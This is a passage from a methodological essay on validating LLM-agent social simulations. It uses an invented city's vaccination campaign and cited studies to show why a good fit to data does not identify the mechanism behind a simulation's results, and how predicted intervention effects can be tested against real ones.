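Van Loon and Kanopka's software guide, *Introduction to Mixed-Subjects Designs with the mixedsubjects Package* (2026), recommends differences with separate weights when both predictions are available and positively correlated. It also calculates how best to spend $5,000 if a human answer costs $5 and a prediction costs one cent. Even when the predictions are quite accurate, the best plan spends $4,850 on 970 people and only $150 on simulating another 7,500.

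Tests on real experiments show smaller gains. Arbour, Ben-Michael and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Assisted Variance Reduction in Randomized Experiments*, used GPT-5.4 to build digital twins for two 600-person experiments on opt-in and opt-out wording, one about organ donation and the other about green energy. The correlation between twins and people was 0.13 for organ donation and 0.37 for green energy. Unweighted correction raised the variance by 36% for organ donation and 8% for green energy. Ordinary regression with the twin's answer as an extra variable, which estimates the weight from the data, lowered the variance by 2% for organ donation and 14% for green energy.

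Arbour and colleagues also tried a form of substitution on the same data, using the twin's answer for the condition each person had not experienced. Among people, the wording changed the share choosing green energy by 25 percentage points. The substituted answers gave an effect of 20 points in the opposite direction.

*Leveraging Large Language Models to Improve Precision in Randomized Controlled Trials* (2026) reports a much larger gain. In one setting of a case study, the improvement was comparable to adding nearly 50% more participants. That would correspond to a correlation of almost 0.6, which is well above most of the other results but possible when the model has informative material about each participant.

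Simpler data may predict people's answers better than an agent does. In an experiment on an online platform, Arbour and colleagues found that a language model's predictions reduced the variance by 1.3%, each user's past behaviour reduced it by 15.5%, and the two together reduced it by 16.4%. The invented city's register already shows who has had earlier doses and how promptly, so the team should try using that record as the predictor before it pays for 10,400 agents.

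### Where there are no human answers

The correction adjusts one estimate but doesn't change the agents. They still overstate willingness to have a booster by 7 points, so if the team runs the simulation forward and the agents copy one another, the error may grow or shrink in ways the survey didn't measure.

The correction helps little with small groups. If the 400 respondents are spread evenly over 20 neighbourhoods, each neighbourhood has 20 respondents and a margin of error of about 21 points, which a simulation with a correlation of 0.3 would reduce to about 20. Applying the citywide correction to every neighbourhood gives a smaller apparent margin of error, but it assumes that the simulation is equally wrong everywhere, which the subgroup tests described earlier give good reason to doubt. The sample cannot validly correct results for a group with no respondents, such as residents who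 never answer surveys. It also cannot validly correct results for a later period, because a scandal at the health department could change people's answers but not the agents'.

If nobody has experienced a policy, the survey can measure the model discrepancy only under present conditions. Suppose the simulation predicts that 70% of adults would accept a booster without published neighbourhood figures and 74% with them. Correcting both predictions by subtracting 7 points gives 63% and 67%, so the predicted effect of publication is still 4 points. The team could ask its 400 respondents how they would react to published figures, but their answers would correct only the simulation of what people say they would do. Correcting the predicted effect on behaviour would require data from residents who had seen such figures.

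## Telling apart mechanisms that fit the same data

No resident of the invented city has seen published neighbourhood figures, so the predicted effect of publishing them depends on why the simulated residents get vaccinated. The twelve monthly figures may provide very little evidence about their reasons.

Suppose the team builds two versions of the simulation with simple hand-written rules (all figures are invented). In the copying version, agents follow their neighbours. The share of unvaccinated agents who get vaccinated each month is 4%, plus 1.37 percentage points for every ten percentage points of uptake so far. In the appointment version, agents ignore their neighbours and get vaccinated when they find an available appointment nearby. The clinics add sessions throughout the year, so the share of unvaccinated agents who find one rises each month.

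In the copying version, the share of unvaccinated agents who get vaccinated each month climbs from 4.0% in month one to 11.8% in month twelve. If the clinics add sessions at the right pace, the appointment version produces the same twelve values, so the two curves are identical. An exact match would be a coincidence, but with a tolerance of two percentage points, many other paces would also fit. The two versions give different results once the city publishes its figures, because publication doubles the influence of neighbours in the copying version and has no effect in the appointment version.

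| | Copying | Appointments |
|---|---|---|
| Uptake after 6 months | 29% | 29% |
| Uptake after 12 months | 62% | 62% |
| Uptake after 15 months, without publication | 75% | 74% |
| Uptake after 15 months, with publication | 83% | 74% |
| Effect of publication | 8 points | none |

Publication is worthwhile if it adds at least three points, so the officials should publish if residents copy their neighbours, but not if residents are waiting for appointments. The data from the first twelve months fit both versions equally well.

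### Different parameters, rules or language models

Hydrologists, who model how rain becomes river flow, have argued about this problem for decades. In *A manifesto for the equifinality thesis*, Beven (2005) uses "equifinality" for a situation in which many different models fit the available data acceptably and are hard to reject. The term has a long history in the study of landforms, where different processes can produce similar shapes, so the shape alone may not reveal its cause. Beven considers equifinality normal in any model with more parameters than the data can determine. Modellers tend to add detail to represent another hypothesis, and the detail brings new parameters, often without new data to set them.

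Sometimes the rule is right and only its parameters are uncertain. Borile, Lenti and colleagues (2025), in *Bias and Identifiability in the Bounded Confidence Model*, studied a standard model of opinion change. Two agents meet at random, and if their opinions are close enough, each moves a fraction of the way towards the other. The researcher has to estimate how close the opinions must be and how large the fraction is. Borile and colleagues generated their data from the model itself and assumed that the researcher knew everyone's starting opinion, who met whom, and which meetings changed anyone's mind, far more than a vaccination register records. For some values of the two parameters, the fit still had several separate peaks, so a search could settle on the wrong pair.

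The copying and appointment versions have different rules, so searching the parameters of one cannot produce the other. The 60 settings kept from the city's earlier search predicted effects between a one-point drop and a six-point gain. The copying version predicts an eight-point gain, which falls outside that range because all 60 settings used variations of a single set of rules.

Different language models can also produce the same output for different reasons. In *Poor Man's Agentic Modeling*, Igor Itkin showed agents a list of other agents' opinions and asked which opinion they would adopt, repeating an earlier experiment with six models. Agents followed a three-to-one majority regardless of the list's length. Claude Opus 4.8 also followed narrow majorities in long lists, but GPT-4o did so less reliably as the list grew. Itkin estimates that GPT-4o agents would stop reaching consensus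 at a population of roughly 900, while Opus agents would have no such limit. Testing the two models only on lopsided majorities would not have revealed this difference.

### What EconAgent's correlation identifies

*EconAgent* (2023) simulates an economy in which each household is an LLM agent with a name, an age and a job. Every month, the agent decides how much to work and consume. Conventional code collects taxes and sets interest rates. *Shachi* (2025), a software framework that can swap EconAgent's language model for others, describes runs in which 100 agents do this for 240 months.

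EconAgent's published results include two patterns familiar from real economies. When unemployment was high, inflation and output both tended to be low. The correlation with unemployment was −0.619 for inflation (the Phillips curve) and −0.918 for output (Okun's law).

Itkin rebuilt EconAgent's market and ran it with agents that tossed a coin each month to decide whether to work. These agents produced Okun's law even more strongly than the published simulation, with a correlation of −0.998, because output in EconAgent depends almost entirely on how many agents are working. Comparing output with unemployment is therefore close to comparing a number with itself, and reproducing Okun's law in this market is no evidence about how the agents behave.

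The Phillips curve is more informative, because the market has no direct link from employment to wages. Itkin investigated what produces the curve by fitting a simple twelve-parameter stand-in to a hand-written rule under which agents work more when prices rise. The stand-in gave a correlation of −0.569 ± 0.138, consistent with the published −0.619. A stand-in fitted to a rule without this response to prices gave almost no correlation.

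Itkin then fitted the stand-in to a few thousand real decisions by DeepSeek, varying whether the model reasoned before answering and how strongly the prompt described inflation, while keeping the underlying numbers the same.

| DeepSeek's decisions | Plain wording | Stronger wording |
|---|---|---|
| Without reasoning | −0.43 | +0.04 |
| With reasoning | −0.73 | −0.66 |

Related models given a reasoning prompt produced −0.78 and −0.84. Population size mattered too, as the same fitted rule gave −0.29 with 20 agents and −0.86 with 500. One of these combinations comes close to the published −0.619, but Itkin concludes that none reproduces it robustly and that the exact number is specific to the model and the prompt. Itkin did not run the language models that EconAgent originally used, so the published figure may be repeatable with them. Even then, it would describe one model, one prompt and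 one population size, which is not enough to conclude that LLM agents behave like households.

The study also tested three behaviours that might produce a correlation of −0.619. Letting agents work more when prices rise could push the correlation as far as −0.80. Changing how much they consume as the economy rises and falls could push it only to about −0.43, and letting employment feed back on willingness to work made it positive. Only the first behaviour can therefore explain −0.619. At weaker correlations, where the first two both fit, one further observation can tell them apart, such as whether agents consume a larger or smaller share of their money when unemployment is high.

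Itkin finds this encouraging because one number, or at most two, was enough to identify the mechanism. That is true if the right mechanism is among the three candidates. Nobody has ruled out that a fourth rule, or a mixture of rules, could also produce −0.619. DeepSeek's result with plain wording and no reasoning, −0.43, is about the limit of what the consumption rule can produce, so someone who knew only that figure could not have told which rule produced it.

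### Checking several patterns at once

*Pattern-oriented modeling of agent-based complex systems* (Grimm, Revilla and colleagues, 2005) brings together a strategy that ecologists developed for telling mechanisms apart in models of individual plants and animals. The modeller requires a single model to reproduce several patterns, at different levels and over different scales of space and time. A pattern is any regularity in the data, such as a curve, a gap between groups or a typical delay. Modellers can often tune a wrong mechanism to fit one pattern, but fitting several that depend on different parts of the process is much harder.

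Beven describes an early case in which testing models against several kinds of data ruled out nearly all of them. In 1968, the geophysicist Frank Press generated five million random models of the Earth's interior. He compared them with 97 periods at which the planet vibrates, the travel times of two kinds of seismic wave, and the planet's mass and moment of inertia. The standard model of the time failed, and only six of the random models passed every test. Press dropped three of those because they were physically implausible.

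To use pattern-oriented validation on the invented city, the team would first write down the rival mechanisms. Besides copying and appointments, a third version might have agents respond to news reports. The team would then look for patterns on which the rivals disagree, at the level of individuals, groups and the whole population. It would calibrate all three versions on the uptake curve alone and keep the other patterns for the test. The results might look like this (again, all figures are invented):

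| Pattern | City's records | Copying | Appointments | News |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uptake after 12 months (used for calibration) | 62% | 62% | 62% | 62% |
| Households where the second adult follows the first within one to eight weeks | 38% | 41% | 15% | 14% |
| Gap in uptake between homes near a clinic and homes far from one | 4 points | 3 points | 21 points | 1 point |
| Rise in weekly vaccinations after a major news report | 6% | 4% | 0% | 55% |

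The appointment version fails badly on households and distance, and the news version fails on households and timing. The copying version comes close to the data on all three. These comparisons count as tests only because the team kept the patterns out of calibration. If the copying version had included a parameter for how much extra weight agents give to people they live with, the team could easily have adjusted it to match the 38%.

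A pattern's details determine which explanations it can rule out. The household figure leaves out couples vaccinated in the same week, because people who book together form clusters without copying anyone. But adults who share a home also tend to share opinions, and two willing adults may well get vaccinated a few weeks apart without influencing each other. A fourth version, with shared opinions and no copying, might pass all three tests, and in that version publication would have no effect. The team would have to find a pattern that distinguishes shared opinions from copying, perhaps by asking residents what they knew about their neighbours before they decided. *From theory to practice in pattern oriented modelling* (2021), a set of guidelines for ecologists, treats the choice of patterns partly as a way to find gaps in the data and decide what to collect next.

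If a team rejects every mechanism that misses any pattern, it will sometimes reject the right one. If each test wrongly rejects the right mechanism 5% of the time, at least one of three independent tests will reject it 14% of the time, and at least one of ten will reject it 40% of the time. The team therefore has to decide in advance how large a miss is enough to reject a mechanism, as in history matching, and allow for the number of patterns.

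Sometimes every version of a model fails. Beven cites a river-basin model for which every set of parameters failed ten of thirteen tests, and a model of algae in a Dutch lake whose builders had to widen their limits by half before any version passed. Such a failure can mean that every version leaves something out. In the city, for example, some residents may copy while others wait for appointments. A mixture of the two versions might then fit, though neither would alone. The mixture adds an unknown, the share of residents who copy, and the team would need another pattern to estimate it.

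### Why ten correlated patterns are not ten tests

A team can easily lengthen its list of successes by reporting mostly the same fact in different ways. Besides total uptake, the invented simulation might match uptake among men and among women, the number of doses used, the number of residents still unvaccinated, and uptake at the end of each month. The copying and appointment versions agree on all twelve monthly figures, so those figures can't help the team choose between them.

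In less extreme cases, the value of extra patterns depends on how strongly their errors are correlated. If the errors of k measurements all have correlation ρ with one another, their average is as precise as the average of

k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

independent measurements. For ten measurements, this is 1.8 when the correlation is 0.5 and 1.1 when it is 0.9.

The effect is larger for pass-or-fail tests. Suppose a wrong mechanism has a 20% chance of passing each of ten tests. Its chance of passing all ten is about one in ten million if the tests are independent, but 20% if they always pass or fail together.

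Beven makes the same point about rivers. A modeller can score a simulated flow by its squared errors, its errors at the peaks and the squared errors of its logarithm, but a different kind of measurement, such as the water's chemistry, adds more information. Beven also reports that measurements from many points within a river basin have done disappointingly little to eliminate rival models of its flow, partly because each point may need its own parameter values. The same could happen with the city's 20 neighbourhoods. If the team gives each neighbourhood its own level of willingness, it can match all 20 uptake figures under any of the mechanisms.

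The team can check its list of patterns with runs it already has. If two patterns pass and fail together in nearly every setting, they count as roughly one test. The team should also try Itkin's coin-toss check and drop any pattern that agents without behaviour reproduce. With LLM agents, patterns that look unrelated may share a source. For example, a language model trained on studies of vaccination campaigns may have learned from them both that couples follow each other and that uptake slows after a few months.

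### Whether prediction is enough

The copying and appointment versions have readable rules, so the team knows which mechanisms it is choosing between. An LLM agent that reads news, messages and clinic notices could be copying its neighbours, waiting for an appointment or doing something nobody has thought of, and different personas might do different things. Taillandier, Zucker and colleagues (2026), in *From the Fluency Fallacy to the Micro-to-Macro Validity Gap*, argue that this changes the nature of equifinality. Researchers can test and reject a conventional model's explicit rules, but they cannot directly test a mechanism hidden in a language model, which can produce plausible totals even when it is badly flawed. Asking the agents for their reasons does not reliably reveal the mechanism, since models' written explanations rarely mentioned the later events that had improved their forecasts.

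A 2026 position paper from the International Conference on Machine Learning, *LLM Social-Simulation Agents in the Wild Cannot Serve as Social Scientific Evidence*, turns this into an argument about what a good prediction can establish. It accepts that simulations with GPT-4 correlate strongly with the results of human experiments across hundreds of comparisons, including some published after the model's training cutoff. But it names three processes that could produce the same output:

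- The language model retrieves a pattern it learned in training.
- The agents comply with the role that the prompt gives them.
- The agents influence one another, and the result emerges from their interaction.

In the city, agents might reach 62% because the model has read about many similar campaigns, because the personas describe people who would mostly accept a vaccine, or because agents persuade each other. Many mixtures of the three would fit equally well. The paper concludes that predictive fit alone cannot show that anything emerged from interaction, and that a simulation becomes evidence about people only when its builders state and test the assumptions that link output to process.

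The program around the agents may also explain a match with real data. *AI Agents Are Not (Yet) a Panacea for Social Simulation* (2026) warns that choices such as what agents see and when they act can dominate the outcome, although modellers often treat them as implementation details. Itkin's stand-ins provide two examples. In the town of 25 generative agents, news of the Valentine's Day party reached 13 of them. In Itkin's version, it reached about 7 when agents had four acquaintances each and about 19 when they had ten, so a modeller can get close to 13 by changing how many acquaintances each agent has. In a simulated stock market, the same trading rule produced almost no extreme price movements when trades affected prices moderately, and many when trades affected them strongly. A match with real markets would therefore be stronger evidence about the price formula than about the traders.

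*LLM-Based Social Simulations Require a Boundary* objects to dismissing these simulations wholesale, because under the right conditions they reproduce meaningful group-level patterns. The position paper doesn't deny this, but it objects to using simulated answers in place of human ones, which some proponents want to do. Anthis and colleagues, for example, define LLM social simulations as a way to generate data that researchers can use as if they had collected it from human subjects.

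A better reply is that someone who only wants a forecast may not need the true mechanism. Zhao and colleagues give the example of a barometer, which helps predict the weather without influencing it. They argue that when people can check predictions against what happens, those checks may be enough. The position paper also says that simulations may produce forecasts and hypotheses. In the invented city, the copying and appointment versions differ by only about one point after 15 months. If actual uptake is 74.5%, both pass the team's two-point test, and a health department deciding how many doses to order can use either.

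The reply holds only while conditions stay much the same. If the clinics halve their sessions after month twelve, the appointment version reaches 68% by month 15, while the copying version still forecasts 75%. A forecaster who had picked the wrong version would have had no warning, because both fitted perfectly until then. Publishing neighbourhood figures is a similar change, and the city has no outcomes from it to check the forecasts against. Zhao and colleagues say that a model needs plausible mechanisms to forecast the effects of such new interventions, and they quote the philosopher Carl Craver's example of why reproducing the answer isn't enough. Two sticks with logarithmic scales can multiply numbers, but most people multiply in some other way, so even accurate sticks wouldn't show which mistakes people make.

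Zhao and colleagues therefore grade simulations on four levels, according to what their builders have committed to. A first-level simulation is a sandbox with no stated target. At the second level, the builders define a pattern and reproduce it. At the third, they also state which parts of the simulation stand for which real processes, and at the fourth, they give evidence for that mapping. The city's simulation reached the second level when its curve matched the register. Predicting the effect of publication requires at least the third, because the team has to say what publication would change in the simulation.

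### Testing the mechanism directly

Researchers can't read the rule an LLM agent follows, but they can add a rule, remove information or replace the agents, and see what changes. *Exploring Causal Mechanisms with Generative Agent-Based Models* (Liu, Shang and colleagues, 2026) tests candidate mechanisms by adding each one as a sentence in every agent's profile. It compares each run with another that has the same language model, profiles and starting conditions but lacks the sentence, and repeats this with different models and wordings. Of the 23 sentences tested in four simulations, which covered residential segregation, contributions to a shared fund, group discussion and cooperation among changing partners, 12 had a clear effect in the direction predicted beforehand.

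Records of individual actions often revealed more than the effects did. One sentence was meant to make cooperation contagious: "You tend to do what the people around you were doing." Average contributions rose by 1.76 credits, from 5.93, as contagion predicts. But they were already higher in the first period, before any agent had seen what others gave, so copying could not have caused the initial rise. Contagion may still have contributed later. Testing that would require another run in which agents never see one another's contributions.

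The city's team could face this problem if it tells its agents to follow their neighbours, sees uptake rise and concludes that copying drives the curve. If the rise appears in month one, when hardly anyone has been vaccinated, the instruction has probably just made the agents more willing to get vaccinated. The team should then hide the neighbours' decisions from the agents and see whether the curve changes. If it doesn't, the team can't attribute the predicted effect of publishing neighbourhood figures to copying.

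Taillandier and colleagues propose replacing the LLM agents with ones that never interact and choose at random, with the same overall frequencies. If the group-level results stay the same within a margin fixed in advance, interaction explains nothing beyond those frequencies. They have not yet tried this test, and the city example shows one of its limits. Agents with a constant 7.7% chance of getting vaccinated each month also end at 62%, but they reach 38% after six months instead of 29%. The LLM agents would therefore appear to pass, since constant chances can't produce their curve. But the appointment version matches that curve exactly without any interaction, so a difference from the random agents shows only that something changed during the year.

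It helps to change a single step in the agents' decisions. When Itkin gave GPT-4o the number of agents holding each opinion, in addition to the long list, its difficulty with large groups disappeared. DeepSeek had no such difficulty, and its results didn't change. The loss of consensus in large groups of GPT-4o agents therefore seems to come from trouble counting a list and not from how the agents respond to a majority. Anyone who had read it as a finding about large human groups would have been explaining a weakness in one language model. (The added sentence also made the prompt slightly longer, but a separate check suggests that this was not the cause.)

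The results of these experiments also depend on wording. In the shared-fund simulation of Liu and colleagues, a sentence about matching what others are expected to give raised the share of decisions to contribute by 12.0 points when placed at the end of the profile. Moving it near the beginning reduced that increase by 7.9 points. Of the 26 wordings of a sentence about disliking unequal outcomes, half raised contributions and half lowered them. An effect found with one sentence in one place may therefore come from the sentence's wording or position rather than the mechanism it describes.

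To learn whether the same mechanism drives the simulation and people, researchers have to compare the simulation's intermediate steps with human data. The shared-fund simulation is an example. In the human experiment on which it is based, contributions stay high when participants can pay to punish one another. The agents could also punish, and they contributed in 84.8% of their decisions, which looks like sustained cooperation. But agents who had just been punished gave no more in the next period than the others, and 52% of punishments hit agents who were already giving at least their group's average. Contributions also became less frequent over time. When Liu and colleagues added a sentence that made agents readier to punish, punishments rose by 15.6 per run, but contributions became slightly less frequent. A policy that made punishment easier could therefore work among people and fail among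 these agents, and researchers could not tell this from the overall contribution rate alone.

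## Testing predictions about interventions and new conditions

The most direct way to check whether a simulated policy effect holds for people is to compare it with a real one. A treatment effect is the difference between what happens with an intervention and what happens without it. The invented city's twelve monthly figures cover only a year without publication, so matching them doesn't test the effect of publication.

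People may also behave differently once the rules change. The economist Robert Lucas made this argument in 1976 about the models that governments used to plan economic policy. Those models relied on regularities in past data, such as low unemployment in years of high inflation. Lucas argued that such regularities depend on people's expectations, which a new policy changes. Suppose firms hire more when prices rise because they mistake general inflation for stronger demand for their own products. If a government then raises inflation every year to create jobs, firms will come to expect it and stop hiring more, and high inflation will no longer bring low unemployment.

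Something similar could happen in the invented city. Until now, residents who copied their neighbours could see only what people they knew were doing. After publication, a resident who had assumed nearly everyone nearby was vaccinated might read that the figure is 48% and feel less pressure to get vaccinated. Another might read that it is 80% and decide the neighbourhood is already safe enough. The copying version would miss both reactions because it assumes that more vaccinated neighbours always lead to more vaccinations.

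Lucas's remedy was to model what stays the same when policy changes, such as people's preferences, and derive their behaviour under each policy from that. LLM agents may have an advantage here because they can read about a new policy and respond to it, whereas hand-written behavioural rules stay fixed. Whether the agents' responses match people's depends on what the prompts and calibration have fixed. Telling an agent that it "usually puts off appointments" gives it a habit from the old conditions. Manning and Horton's "self-interested but fair" player has something closer to a preference, which could still apply in a new game.

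### Four tests, from weakest to strongest

The weakest test is to predict a later period under the same rules, such as months 13 to 15. This can expose overfitting, but it involves no new intervention.

Predicting uptake in a second city is a somewhat harder test. If the frozen simulation also succeeds there, given only that city's demographics, clinics and news, the team knows that the simulation did not merely fit the first city's peculiarities. But if the second city hasn't published neighbourhood figures either, the test still provides no direct evidence about the effect of publishing them.

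A past intervention is a much more informative test of the simulation if the team keeps it out of calibration. Suppose the mobile clinic that arrived in month eight visited five of the 20 neighbourhoods, and that over the next two months uptake rose by 9 points there and by 5 points elsewhere. If uptake would otherwise have risen equally in both groups, the clinic's effect was 4 points. The team would recalibrate on the first seven months only, run the simulation with and without the clinic, and compare the simulated difference with 4 points. Predicting only that uptake would rise is too easy, because most vaccination campaigns aim to raise uptake and a forecaster who always predicted a rise would often be right.

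Testing a method against one intervention gives only one error, and a small error could be luck. Chetty, Fogel and colleagues (2026), in *Experimentally Validated Digital Twins*, compared their method's estimates with 37 randomised trials. They used machine learning rather than LLM agents. Their "digital twins" are predictions, based on US tax records, of what people in job-training programmes would have earned without the training. They used the trials to estimate how large the method's errors tend to be, rather than to test whether it was free of bias, and found the errors comparable to those of the trials themselves. They then applied the method to places and years without a trial.

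The city's team could do the same with past campaigns in other cities. If the simulation's errors averaged zero with a standard deviation of 3 points, a predicted effect of 4 points would have a 95% range of about −2 to 10 points. That range would apply to publication only if publication resembled the earlier campaigns.

The strongest test is to register a prediction before a new trial. The team could freeze the simulation and register the size of the effect it expects before the city publishes figures for ten neighbourhoods chosen at random. This rules out tuning to the result and leakage.

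Even this test can be inconclusive. Suppose growth in uptake over three months varies between neighbourhoods with a standard deviation of 3 points. The difference in average growth between two groups of ten has a standard error of 3 × √(1/10 + 1/10), or 1.3 points, and a margin of error of about 2.8 points. A measured effect of 2 points would be compatible with both a simulated prediction of 4 points and a forecast of no effect. Residents of the other ten neighbourhoods might also hear about the figures, which would make the comparison less clear. After the trial, the city has its own evidence about publishing the figures, so a successful prediction is mainly useful for the next decision.

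### Seventy survey experiments

The strongest positive evidence comes from a study that Ashwini Ashokkumar, Luke Hewitt and colleagues published in *Nature* in 2026. They collected 70 preregistered survey experiments, which had measured 469 effects in nationally representative US samples totaling 119,330 participants. They gave GPT-4 a description of a hypothetical participant, the message real participants had seen, and the survey question, and asked it to estimate how that person would respond. They used the difference between the simulated responses in two conditions as the predicted effect.

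The predictions correlated strongly with the real effects. The 2024 working paper, *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models* (Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues), reported a correlation of 0.85 on a slightly different set of 476 effects. In the published study, GPT-4 was about as accurate as pooled human forecasts. Correlations stayed high for studies that had not been published or posted when GPT-4's training data ended, so memory of the results cannot explain the success. Openly available models also did well.

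The team also tested predictions of 606 effects from 15 megastudies, which are large experiments that compare many interventions at once. The correlations were lower but similar to those of pooled expert forecasts. This result is probably the more relevant one for officials who must choose among several ways of reaching the same goal.

GPT-4 was less accurate in predicting the sizes of the effects, which it systematically overestimated. The economist Bickley, who commented on the study, says it overestimated them by a factor of about two. Bickley adds that combining GPT-4's predictions with human forecasts was more accurate than using either alone, and that accuracy was somewhat better for white and Republican samples.

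The main archive consists mostly of experiments in which people read a text and then report their attitudes or intentions. The simulated participants answered separately, so they couldn't persuade or copy one another. The city's question is fairly close to these experiments because a published uptake figure is also a text. But the officials care about doses rather than attitudes or intentions, and much of the effect of publishing the figure might come from residents influencing one another.

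They also care about differences between neighbourhoods, which are harder to predict. Publication might encourage residents where uptake is high and discourage them where it is low. Statisticians call this an interaction, meaning that one factor changes the effect of another. *The AI interviewer* reports that in Cui and colleagues' test on published experiments, GPT-4 reproduced 76% of the main effects but only 47% of the interactions.

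*Social Science Moves In Silico* (Miller, 2025) quotes Hewitt as saying that anyone using a model needs to know whether their use is close enough to those for which researchers have validated it, and that in most instances they can't yet be confident that it is. Hewitt would still simulate an experiment on trust in vaccines before running it, to help choose what to test on people.

### Why a high correlation is not enough

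Correlation measures whether larger predictions go with larger effects. It ignores whether the predictions are the right size. Consider three invented programmes, with effects in percentage points:

| Programme | Predicted effect | Observed effect |
|---|---|---|
| Text reminders | 10 | 5 |
| Evening clinics | 6 | 3 |
| Posters | 2 | 1 |

The correlation is 1, but every predicted effect is twice the actual one. If a programme has to raise uptake by at least 4 points to be worth its cost, the city would wrongly approve the evening clinics. The errors are 5, 3 and 1 points, the same as if the city had predicted no effect for every programme, so predictions can correlate perfectly with the results and still be no more accurate than a forecast made without a model.

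A correlation can also be high because it pools experiments with very different effect sizes. Suppose three messages in one experiment have effects of 1, 2 and 3 points, and the model predicts 3, 2 and 1. In another experiment the effects are 11, 12 and 13, and the model predicts 13, 12 and 11. The correlation across all six messages is 0.95, although the model ranked the messages in reverse order within each experiment. A city that used the model to choose a message would have picked the least effective one in each experiment.

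Validation reports should therefore give the average error in the original units, compare it with the error of a no-effect forecast, and show the slope of observed effects against predicted ones. The slope in the table above is 0.5, so halving new predictions would correct their inflation if they are inflated by the same factor as those in the table.

### Predicting field experiments

Field experiments measure what people do in ordinary life, so they are closer to policy decisions than surveys are. *Predicting Field Experiments with Large Language Models* (Chen, Hu and Lu, 2025) tested whether a GPT model could predict 1,261 conclusions from 276 field experiments published in leading economics journals. For each conclusion, the model read a description of the experiment and chose between the true conclusion, its opposite, and a statement that there was no relationship. It chose correctly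 78% of the time, compared with 33% for random guessing.

When Chen and colleagues repeated each question, the model was right nearly every time on 71% of the conclusions and wrong nearly every time on 18%, so averaging more runs would not help. Experiments involving ethnicity, social norms and ethical dilemmas were especially difficult. This may be a problem for the city, because publishing neighbourhood figures works largely through social norms. The test also covered only the direction of effects, and Chen and colleagues removed numbers from conclusions such as "job training increases income by 30%".

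A newer study, Vivalt's *Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?* (2026), did test forecasts of effect size, and used much better models. It gave the models the registered plans of economics studies, nearly all randomised trials, and asked them to forecast each effect. The main sample has 1,459 effects from 36 papers whose results first became public in 2026, after the models' training cutoffs. The newest model, GPT-6 Astra, forecast 862 effects from the 21 papers released since May. Its median error was 0.053 standard deviations of the outcome, and its average error was 0.098. Its mean squared error was 0.021, compared with 0.040 for predicting no effect and 0.035 for predicting the average effect in the other papers.

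The forecasts were also close to the right size. The line of best fit had a slope of 0.86 for GPT-6 Astra and 0.90 for Claude Fable 5, whereas a twofold overestimate would give a slope of 0.5. The models' stated ranges were about the right width, and wider ranges went with larger errors, so a user can judge from the width when to be careful.

This is impressive, but the errors are often too large for the city to tell whether an effect reaches three percentage points. An outcome that 62% of people have, such as vaccination, has a standard deviation of 48.5 points, which makes GPT-6 Astra's median error 2.6 points and its average error 4.8. Part of this error is noise in the trials themselves. Vivalt's forecasts also involve no simulated people, because the model reads the plan and gives a number. They are evidence that language models contain a good deal of information about treatment effects.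 They also give the city's team a baseline to beat, since one such forecast costs far less than simulating 10,000 agents.

Simulated effects can also be too small. Spotify's *When Can LLMs Replace Humans in A/B Tests?* describes thousands of online experiments that randomly assigned readers different headlines for the same story. GPT-4o mini predicted how often a typical reader would click on each headline, and its predictions recovered only 39% of the real effect. They would need to be multiplied by about 2.6, while the predictions in the *Nature* study needed halving and Vivalt's needed only a slight reduction. If the city's simulation predicts an effect of 4 points, these corrections would change it to roughly 10, 2 or 3.5. Only some of those effects would justify publication, and the team needs held-out interventions of its own to choose between the corrections.

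### Two vaccination trials

The evidence closest to the city's question is less encouraging. *Synthetic Participants for Real Interventions* (Batistoni, Beretta and colleagues, 2026) simulated the participants of two field trials that promoted COVID-19 vaccination, one in rural Ghana and one in Sweden. The treatments included cash payments and health messages, and administrative records confirmed who got vaccinated. The study tested GPT-4o and four open models, both as released and after fine-tuning.

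Without data from the trials themselves, the models predicted vaccination rates poorly, with errors of up to 75 percentage points. In Sweden, paying people 200 kronor raised vaccination by 4.7 points among the participants held back for testing. After fine-tuning on other vaccination experiments and surveys, the four open models predicted effects of 45, 20, 8 and −5 points.

GPT-4o looked much better, with an estimate of 4.2 points. But 4.2 is closer to the figure published for the whole trial than to the 4.7 in the held-out group, and the trial was public before GPT-4o was trained, so the model may have reproduced the published figure from its training data. Leakage does not guarantee a match, however. The open model OLMo 2 failed to reproduce the Swedish trial's results even though the trial is in its published training data.

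Batistoni and colleagues then fine-tuned the open models on a pilot sample, a fifth of each trial. Now the simulated vaccination rates mostly came within sampling error of the real ones. A team that checked only those rates would have declared the simulation validated. The treatment effects told a different story, as the typical errors (root-mean-square, in percentage points) show:

| Forecast | Sweden, five effects | Ghana, three effects |
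|---|---|---|
| Models fine-tuned on the pilot | 2.3 to 3.0 | 6.1 to 13.3 |
| The pilot's own estimates, with no model | 1.7 | 11.9 |
| No effect at all | 2.3 | 10.2 |
| Error that sampling noise alone can produce | up to 3.5 | up to 14.3 |

In Sweden, the fine-tuned models did no better than a forecast of no effect, and in Ghana none beat that forecast by more than chance could explain. The models had mostly learned the pilot results, including their chance errors. In the Swedish pilot, the payment happened to raise vaccination by only 1.6 points, and the models put its effect at 1.6 to 2.8. In Ghana, everyone in a village received the same treatment, and villages differed greatly from one another. As a result, the larger cash payment appeared to lower vaccination by 6.9 points in the pilot, but it raised vaccination by 11.2 points in the held-out villages.

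Accurate predictions about individuals did not help either. In Sweden, the fine-tuned models predicted fairly well who would get vaccinated, thanks to questions about vaccine attitudes, but they still missed the effect of the payment. Missing a five-point effect entirely barely changes the average squared error. If 62% of a group get vaccinated, predicting a probability of 62% for everyone gives an error of 0.236, and predicting 57% gives 0.238. Fine-tuning for accurate individual predictions therefore rewards the model very little for getting the effect right.

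These trials show that a simulation can reproduce the vaccination rate in every arm of a trial without giving any useful information about what the treatments do. The noise was too great to tell whether the models had learned anything about the interventions. The models are also older and weaker than those Vivalt tested on more recent trials.

### When agents interact

There is much less evidence on interventions among interacting agents. In *Validating Generative Agent-Based Models of Social Norm Enforcement*, Cross, Haber and Yamins propose adding components to the agents until the simulation reproduces known human results, and then using the same agents to predict something new.

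The first case is a game about punishment. One player watches another refuse to share $10 and can pay $2 to reduce that player's winnings by $6. A third player then decides how much money to entrust to the watcher. In the human experiment, people entrusted more money to watchers who had punished, and those watchers returned more. The simplest GPT-4o agents punished every time. Adding personas made their choices vary, but agents trusted punishers no more than anyone else. When the prompt also asked them to think about the other players' intentions, they sent punishers 22% more money, and the punishers returned more.

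Cross and colleagues then made the punishment secret. The share of agents who punished fell from 64.8% to 48.9%, and they interpret the 16-point drop as the part of punishment that people carry out to protect their reputation. They did not test this on people and left it as a hypothesis for future work.

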